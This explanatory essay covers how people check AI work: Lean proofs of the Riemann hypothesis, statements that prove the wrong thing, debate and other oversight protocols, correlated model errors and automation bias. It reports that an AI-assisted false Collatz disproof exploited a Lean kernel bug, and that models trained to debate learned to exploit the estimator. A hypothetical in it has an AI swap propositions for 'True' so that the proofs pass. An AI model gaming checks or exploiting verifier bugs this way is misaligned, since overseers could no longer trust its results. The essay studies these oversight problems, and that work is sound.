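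The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. Mathlib's version states that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each exception does. Zeta is zero at −2, whose real part is not ½, so the statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers.

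The formal hypothesis makes an exception for 1 because of a programming convention. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first announced version of the hypothesis did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false. Because the value is not 0, the exception does not change whether the hypothesis is true.

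*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had also reviewed it. A statement written independently of the proof and reviewed in advance is about as good as a specification gets. Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, some about a wider family of functions, but their statements were part of his release, so readers had to vet them afterwards. The five statements total about twenty lines, not counting the Mathlib definitions they rely on.

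Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without errors and got the same raw export. This takes a powerful computer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files and an export of 61.6 gigabytes. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. An outside reviewer who depends on the author's computer is less independent, so it helped that universities could use their own for the Riemann proof.

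Lean code can change what names and symbols mean, so a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis might be something else. The volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge's code had proved and found that they matched.

**Kernel bugs.** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked from the export, which is plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The fastest checker Sutherland ran, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline for the discovery runs from 6 October to 16 November.

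The slowest checks were unfinished when the communities made their announcement. Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately, but on the morning of 22 November a single run over the whole export had not finished, and Buzzard was waiting for the official comparison tool. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It was much shorter, at about 76,000 lines, which made the full set of checks practical. It passed all six kernels in five hours on the University of Waterloo's computers, according to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

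### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

People had good reason to run so many kernels, because four months earlier Lean's own had accepted an invalid proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel left out a check on one unusual kind of definition, and Kumar's code used the gap. The bug allowed a malicious program to prove any theorem, according to the release note for the repair, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). Developers pushed the repair an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

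The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker with an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

If two checkers each accept a false proof by accident once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false proof once in a million times. That calculation does not hold when a program can try many proofs and keep one that passes both.

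The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson concludes that outside checkers are of little use. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura concludes the opposite, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. I think De Moura's argument is stronger only for people who keep their software current, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

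Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs. Under close human supervision, AI models wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that Lean's official kernel checked this proof. A bug in that kernel would do harm only if the proof happened to depend on it, so the circularity is less worrying than it looks. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against faults in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program.

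Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### Proving the wrong statement

Proof kernels confirm only the statement in the file, no matter how many of them accept the proof. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Anthropic's AI proved, which requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

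Anyone who tried to prove Buzzard's statement would discover the mistake, because no proof would compile. A statement that is too weak causes more trouble because its proof does compile. The extreme case is a statement that is vacuously true because nothing meets its conditions. "Every van in the yard has working brakes" is true if the yard is empty. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan found a similar gap in a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The definition of a solution put no condition on the region where the solution had to hold, so anyone could satisfy it by choosing an empty region.

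A careless translation could do the same damage on a large scale. Suppose an AI translates the correctness proof of a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer, from one proof assistant to another, and replaces 1,000 of its propositions with "True". Any proof assistant will accept a proof of "True" at once. A reviewer who counts finished proofs would see 1,000 successes, even though none of them would establish anything about the compiler, such as that compiled programs behave like their source code.

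Defective statements also distort the tests used to compare AI systems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined a well-known set of 488 competition problems and found that the formal and informal versions disagreed in more than half. A system can't solve a problem if the translation made it false, and gets undeserved credit if the translation made it easy.

Sometimes the formal statement is sound but is not the one readers care about. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it published in October 2026. The Xena post reports that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code always includes the paper's main theorem, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code"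 could easily assume that it does.

A written proof can also differ from the code that is supposed to confirm it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The formal theorem stands, because Lean checked a complete argument for it. But the written proof uses a different argument, so the Lean check is no evidence that the written reasoning works. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the worst-case results about long delivery routes, this result concerns every possible text, and it doesn't stop a specialist from settling what twenty particular lines mean.

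Twenty lines is unusually few, however. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

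A compiled proof is evidence that the definitions include all of the groups, because if one were missing, the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. But if a definition were so loose that it let in things that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than intended and the proof would still compile. Somebody has to read the definitions to rule that out.

### Doses, rotas and strikes

Nobody has written a complete specification, even a flawed one, for most decisions in medicine, law or war. Whether a treatment is good depends on how the patient will respond and what they are willing to tolerate. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't define how much harm a given advantage can justify. A programmer could set that limit, and a checker could then confirm that a strike complied with it. But setting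 the limit is most of the decision, and the programmer would have done it long before anyone saw the target.

Many parts of these decisions have exact limits. Suppose a hospital allows at most 40 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight a day. A patient who weighs 60 kilograms may have 2,400 milligrams a day, so four daily doses of 500 milligrams, or 2,000 in total, is within the limit. A pharmacist can check this in seconds, and a small program can check it for every prescription in the hospital.

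A certificate can be valid for an unsafe dose if the patient's weight is entered incorrectly. If a nurse enters the same patient's weight in pounds, the program treats it as 132 kilograms and allows 5,280 milligrams. Four doses of 1,200 milligrams would then pass, even though they total twice the safe amount.

Timetables suit the method especially well, because a program can prove that a request is impossible. For example, a ward needs two nurses on each of seven nights, a total of 14 night shifts. Only four nurses are willing to work nights, and the ward's rules allow each of them three night shifts a week, so they can cover only 12. A manager can see from this that no rota will satisfy both requirements, without reading any of the rotas the program tried. The manager still has to decide whether to hire someone or relax a rule, because the proof shows only that the current request is impossible.

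In court, software can certify that an appeal arrived within 30 days, but not that a late appellant had a good excuse. A military planning system could certify that no aim point lies within 500 metres of any school on a list. If the list is old, as press reports say the intelligence on Minab was, a building that has since become a school will pass the check.

Partial certificates are still useful because a doctor who doesn't have to recalculate doses can spend the 12 minutes deciding whether the patient should have the drug at all. But a row of confirmed limits could make the whole recommendation look confirmed, as the green ticks may have done for people who reviewed the web agent's work. A screen could reduce that risk by listing what nobody has checked, such as "weight entered by hand" or "patient's wishes not recorded", next to the limits that passed.

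### Knowing that a result holds and knowing why

Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of his own proof. Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Some uses of the theorem don't require that understanding. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician can now use any of them without knowing anything about the proof.

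Anyone who wants to extend the method to other problems has to understand it, and that work has only started. At one line a second, a person could read Sernau's compact version in 21 hours, but they would not learn the number theory by reading Lean code that fast. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 smaller claims, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter account published on 2 December, also leaves out the derivation of a central estimate.

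People can't always rely on a proof just because they can read it. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil had heard from readers who said that AI models had helped them find problems in the proof, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

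The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his profession should give less credit for proving a result first and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining and refereeing the result. McBurnett quotes him as especially valuing the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Sernau's compact version is less than half a per cent of the original's length, which may help people look for the right proof, but it is still code.

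Some certificates provide both a proof and an explanation. The multipliers for the van, 2 and 1, prove that a load can earn at most $1,100, and they also show what each limit costs the firm. Room for a fifth pallet would raise the maximum by $200, to $1,300, and the ability to chill a fourth pallet would raise it by $100, to $1,200. A manager choosing between a longer van and a bigger refrigerator can get those figures directly from the certificate.

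## Using a second AI system to help a person check the first

Most recommendations in medicine and law come without a certificate. A hospital can instead give the doctor a second AI system that helps check the first. The doctor still makes the decision, but has less to read or a better idea of where to look.

### One patient, three methods

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The hospital's software recommends a blood thinner at the full dose. The drug lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding, and it builds up in the body if the kidneys are weak. The software used a kidney test from 14 months ago. A test from last week, in a letter from another clinic, shows that her kidney function is now much worse.

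In critique, a second model looks for flaws in the recommendation. The doctor sees the recommendation and a list of objections, one of which is that a newer kidney test exists. The doctor opens the letter to check whether the objection is true, then decides whether it changes the dose. This takes a minute or two, while finding the letter without a hint could take the whole appointment.

Critics also raise false alarms. Suppose an insurer's software makes 600 recommendations a day, 12 of them wrong, and a critic objects to 10 of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewers then have 39 objections to check, about a quarter of them justified. At 12 minutes each, this takes under eight hours, well within the 12 hours they have. But if the critic objected to 20 per cent of the sound recommendations, they would need more than 25 hours. A lack of objections is also hard to interpret,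 because the critic may have found nothing wrong or may have missed the same evidence as the first system.

In decomposition, the system splits the large question into parts that a person can judge. Here the parts are how likely a stroke is this year without the drug, how likely a serious bleed is with it, how much of the drug the patient's kidneys can clear, and which of the two outcomes she fears more. The doctor sees a proposed answer to each question, with the evidence for it, and decides whether each answer is right and whether together they support the full dose. A pharmacist could take the kidney question, and only the patient can answer the last one.

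The question can be split badly. If the patient takes ibuprofen, which also raises the risk of bleeding, and none of the smaller questions mentions her other medicines, every answer may look reasonable while the conclusion is dangerous. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described a version in which models take over most of the small tasks. One model learns to imitate a person doing them, and the next learns to imitate that person working with a team of such models. The process repeats, and each round can handle a larger question.

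In debate, one model argues for the full dose and another argues that the patient's kidneys are too weak for it. The first cites her normal test, and the second responds that the test is 14 months old and points to last week's letter. The doctor reads the exchange, checks one date, and decides which side gave the more accurate and useful information. Neither model has to be neutral, and one of them will usually be arguing for the wrong answer.

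### Why a debate might settle questions that the judge could not

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a debate game as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one earns the reward. The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

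The doctor has less to check because the doctor looks at only a small part of the argument. Suppose a complete case for the full dose splits into two claims, each of those into two more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom level has 1,024 small claims, too many for the doctor to check. If one of them is false and the opponent knows which one, the opponent can point to the faulty half at every level. After ten choices, the doctor has a single claim to check.

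The 2018 paper showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks could reach the right answer to any problem in the complexity class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They include all of NP and probably much more. But the proof assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false claim.

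### An error that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the idea with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but not which, because being able to tell reliably would amount to being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long. They were more worried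 about the physics questions, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

In the argument with 1,024 small claims, an opponent who has to guess at every level has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. Otherwise, the doctor checks a true claim and concludes that the argument is sound. The honest debater can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a correct argument. Still, the doctor cannot dismiss the objection, because an argument with 100 necessary steps, each independently 99 per cent likely to be right, has only a 37 per cent chance of being right throughout.

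Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to search for errors, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They thought many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Decomposition has the same limit, because a person who checks some of the parts has no better way to find the false one.

*Debate update* left the problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) presented protocols in which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge, which loses much of the saving.

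### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent does not have to find the error. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each of them is true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that its probability is too low or too high. They split that claim in the same way and continue until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The person sees only this last claim and decides whether it is true.

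If the prover bets that the last probability is too low, it scores

t − p,

where p is the estimator's probability and t is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. For a bet that p is too high, the score is p − t. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither model knows which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent probability of being true and adds that exactly one must be false, so the whole argument fails. If the prover bets that the probability is too low for any claim, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages zero, as does betting that it is too high. Hiding the error earns the prover nothing, whereas in the older game it would have won nine debates in ten. If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, each bet on "too low" gains 0.1.

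The protocol protects against false arguments quite generally, but an honest prover is sure to win only under demanding assumptions. The prover must know the right answer to every claim in its own argument, and the person must judge the last claim correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts cannot greatly change the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, s. If each part of an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability s × ε of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If ten of them are wrong at random, each of the 40 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, which gives s = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all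 hold has s = 10, because ten separate doubts of 1 per cent can add up to a doubt of 10 per cent.

The honest prover's guaranteed average score is only 1/s^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, the guarantee is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the chain of ten steps, on a scale where the last bet is worth at most one point. Anyone training models this way would need to detect very small rewards. The theorem's limit on the estimator's work also grows eightfold with every extra claim per level, so the limit includes a factor of about a billion when a question is split into ten parts.

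The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call erring on the side of safety. But for the woman with atrial fibrillation, wrongly rejecting the argument for a blood thinner could lead to a stroke.

The main theorem in the first version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. A forum post about the first version, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines another weakness, which that version had acknowledged. The paper's method of building stable arguments relied on independent pieces of evidence, but the judge could not verify that they were independent. If 30 of the 40 favourable drug studies used the same patient database, one fault in the database could overturn the majority.

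Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play the two roles on reading-comprehension questions, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. Training failed to produce truthful arguments. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou argue that the failure has a more fundamental cause than model size, but they used small models, starting with a Llama model of one billion parameters. Their experiment suggests that incentives that look good in theory may not produce truthful arguments in training, but it is weak evidence about what the strongest models would learn.

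### What happened with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge could not see, because the quotations gave the judge new facts. When AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

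Carro and colleagues' own experiments are the newest and closer to what a doctor would face. They recruited judges online who had no expertise in the ten scientific and technical topics debated, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The copies had no secret text to quote, so their advantage over the judges was what they already knew.

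| Help for the judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two models | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by the judges' confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A gain this large from debate would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.028). But the percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about one time in eleven. The debates clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but it is less clear that they made a single judge much more accurate than guessing. The nine-point gap between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

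Voting did better, and discussion among the judges added nothing to the gains from the debate. The judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. In a larger pool that included the judges who went on to discuss the question, judgments made with at least 85 per cent confidence after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgments were that confident. An error rate of one in four is far too high for a hospital to prescribe on the basis of these judgments and send only the rest to a specialist.

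A hospital might also want a cheaper AI model to judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tested this with more than 75,000 AI judgments. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which might be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Many of the AI judges already knew the facts and had little to gain, so this was a hard test of debate, but Gemma-3-4B still did worse with debate than without it.

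The debate topics needed only short arguments, so the experiments don't test whether judges can cope with obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

### A judge who already trusts the machine

Unlike the judges in Carro's debates, the doctor in the blood thinner example knows which answer the AI system recommends. The doctor probably also knows that the software is usually right. This knowledge invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

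Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in that position. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. They answered alone, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

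People scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the AI, which scored 75 per cent by itself. The AI improved people's scores, but the two together did not beat the AI alone, as in most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. People who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The arguments helped on the questions the AI got wrong, but they also made people less willing to follow the AI in general. Someone who began undecided would on average have ended up 83 per cent sure of the AI's answer without the arguments and 74 per cent sure with them. Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that the arguments made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A second opinion that makes people doubt right and wrong answers alike will help them catch more errors,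 but it will also lead them to reject more good advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The AI's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, but people still answered 72 of them correctly. In 20 of the 72, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, people noticed contradictions in the AI's responses, pieced the answer together by asking in several ways, or did both. Rephrasing a question may therefore be worth a reviewer's time, at least with models as inconsistent as that one.

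In the second study, people checked long AI-written answers by researching them online, and half also received guidance from the AI on how to check them. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after the research, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic experiment from 2022. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Participants in the original experiment may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know some answers that the model gets wrong.

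### When both systems are wrong together

Even an open-minded doctor learns little from a second system that makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, or 500 of 10,000. A checker that errs independently of the first system and misses 10 per cent of these errors lets 50 through, or 0.5 per cent of all cases. A checker with similar blind spots that misses 60 per cent lets 300 through, or 3 per cent. The two systems agree in all 300, so the doctor sees no disagreement to investigate.

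Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relationship for yes-or-no questions:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two systems' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. With error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the first term is 0.5 per cent. A correlation of 0.38 raises the total to 3 per cent, so the pessimistic example does not require extreme overlap.

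Recent measurements show that AI models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, when random choice would give 33 per cent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models make fewer errors, so the total number they share may still fall, but the errors that remain are harder to catch by comparing the models' answers.

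The same thing happens in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a lawyer could not have told from the votes which one.

Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

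k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. Some of those "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, since people disagreed about many of them too, but a reviewer would expect far more from nine matching opinions.

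Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that their pairwise correlations predicted. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right, though the 5.2 per cent figure rests on only 17 problems.

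The overlap is even greater in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so a firm that asks all three about next year's demand learns little more than it would from asking one.

### Different models, different evidence

The obvious precaution is to buy the checker from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether the model represents a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example with error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, that would reduce the share of cases in which both systems are wrong from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent.

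In practice the benefit was smaller. Both members of a pair accepted the same false claim in 9.8 per cent of cases when the pair came from one family, and in 8.9 per cent when it came from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, at 8.9 against 8.4 per cent. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a buyer would do better to measure how often a particular pair fails together than to choose by company name. The checker's accuracy matters too. In the same example, halving its error rate to 5 per cent while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce shared errors to 2.0 per cent, a larger reduction than switching families would bring.

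A firm can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each question both ways round, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with single models. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of such contradictions as a minimum for the rate of shared errors. In one comparison, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions showed that at least 11 per cent were. The check missed the other false claims because both models had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

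Giving the checker different data or tools could help more than using a different model, because it can remove the cause of a shared error. If both systems read the record with the 14-month-old kidney test, both will probably recommend the full dose, even if different companies built them. A checker that queries the laboratory directly would find last week's result. Similarly, a calculator does not make a language model's arithmetic errors, and a formal proof checker tests each step against fixed rules, however familiar the step sounds. But the studies by Kim, Kohli and Gorbett gave all the models the same text, so they do not show how much a hospital would gain by giving the checker its own sources.

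Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will use AI to verify AI because it is cheap, and will gain false confidence because the systems share blind spots. They base this warning on an economic argument, not a measurement. A hospital could test for the problem in its own systems by giving the checker 200 past recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts. A checker that accepts 20 behaves like the independent one in the example, but if it accepts 120, its approval is not a good reason for the doctor to skip the letter from the other clinic.

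## Why reviewers accept wrong or arbitrary recommendations

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. Psychologists call following a wrong recommendation an error of commission. For example, a doctor may prescribe the full dose of a blood thinner because the software recommended it, even though last week's kidney test, open on the screen, shows that the patient needs a lower dose. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a doctor may not ask about a patient's other medicines because the software doesn't mention that she takes ibuprofen.

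In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), participants monitored gauges in a simulated flying task, and some had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to announce a real event, people who had it responded to the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without an aid. People with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when the gauges contradicted it, even though they knew the gauges were reliable.

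A hospital has to test for the two errors separately. It can plant wrong recommendations in old cases and count how many its doctors follow. To measure omissions, it has to remove a warning that should have appeared and see who notices the problem anyway.

### Mammograms with planted suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on the BI-RADS scale, a standard measure of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, though the researchers controlled which suggestions were right. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

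| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misjudged more than half of the scans. On the 40 later scans, these rates work out to about 62 per cent correct for the inexperienced group and 71 per cent for the very experienced, compared with 70 per cent for copying every suggestion.

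Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestions were correct and 20 per cent when they were wrong. Because the 80 per cent is not an unaided score, the drop includes any help the correct suggestions gave. But even an inexperienced radiologist should rate far more than one scan in five correctly without help, so the wrong suggestions must have caused much of the drop. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of what happens in clinics, and a system that was wrong on 30 per cent of scans would be unusually inaccurate.

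Highly skilled readers can perform worse with software assistance. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. The six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. They may have stopped searching the areas the software left unmarked, which would be an error of omission. Training may not be enough either, since Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had studied AI literacy.

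### Heart sounds from a failing system

A hospital's AI system may also work well for months and then break, perhaps after a software update. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

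The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81 per cent of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people listening without it. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100 per cent by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

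The participants were not necessarily careless, because the figure of 96 per cent gave them a good reason to change their answers. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of heart sounds, the AI is right about 96 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- Doctor right and AI wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032
- Doctor wrong and AI right: 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192

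The AI is therefore right in 0.192 / 0.224 = 86 per cent of disagreements, so a doctor who defers to it usually makes the better choice. The published procedure includes no step where participants learned the correct answer, so they could not easily find out that the 96 per cent no longer applied.

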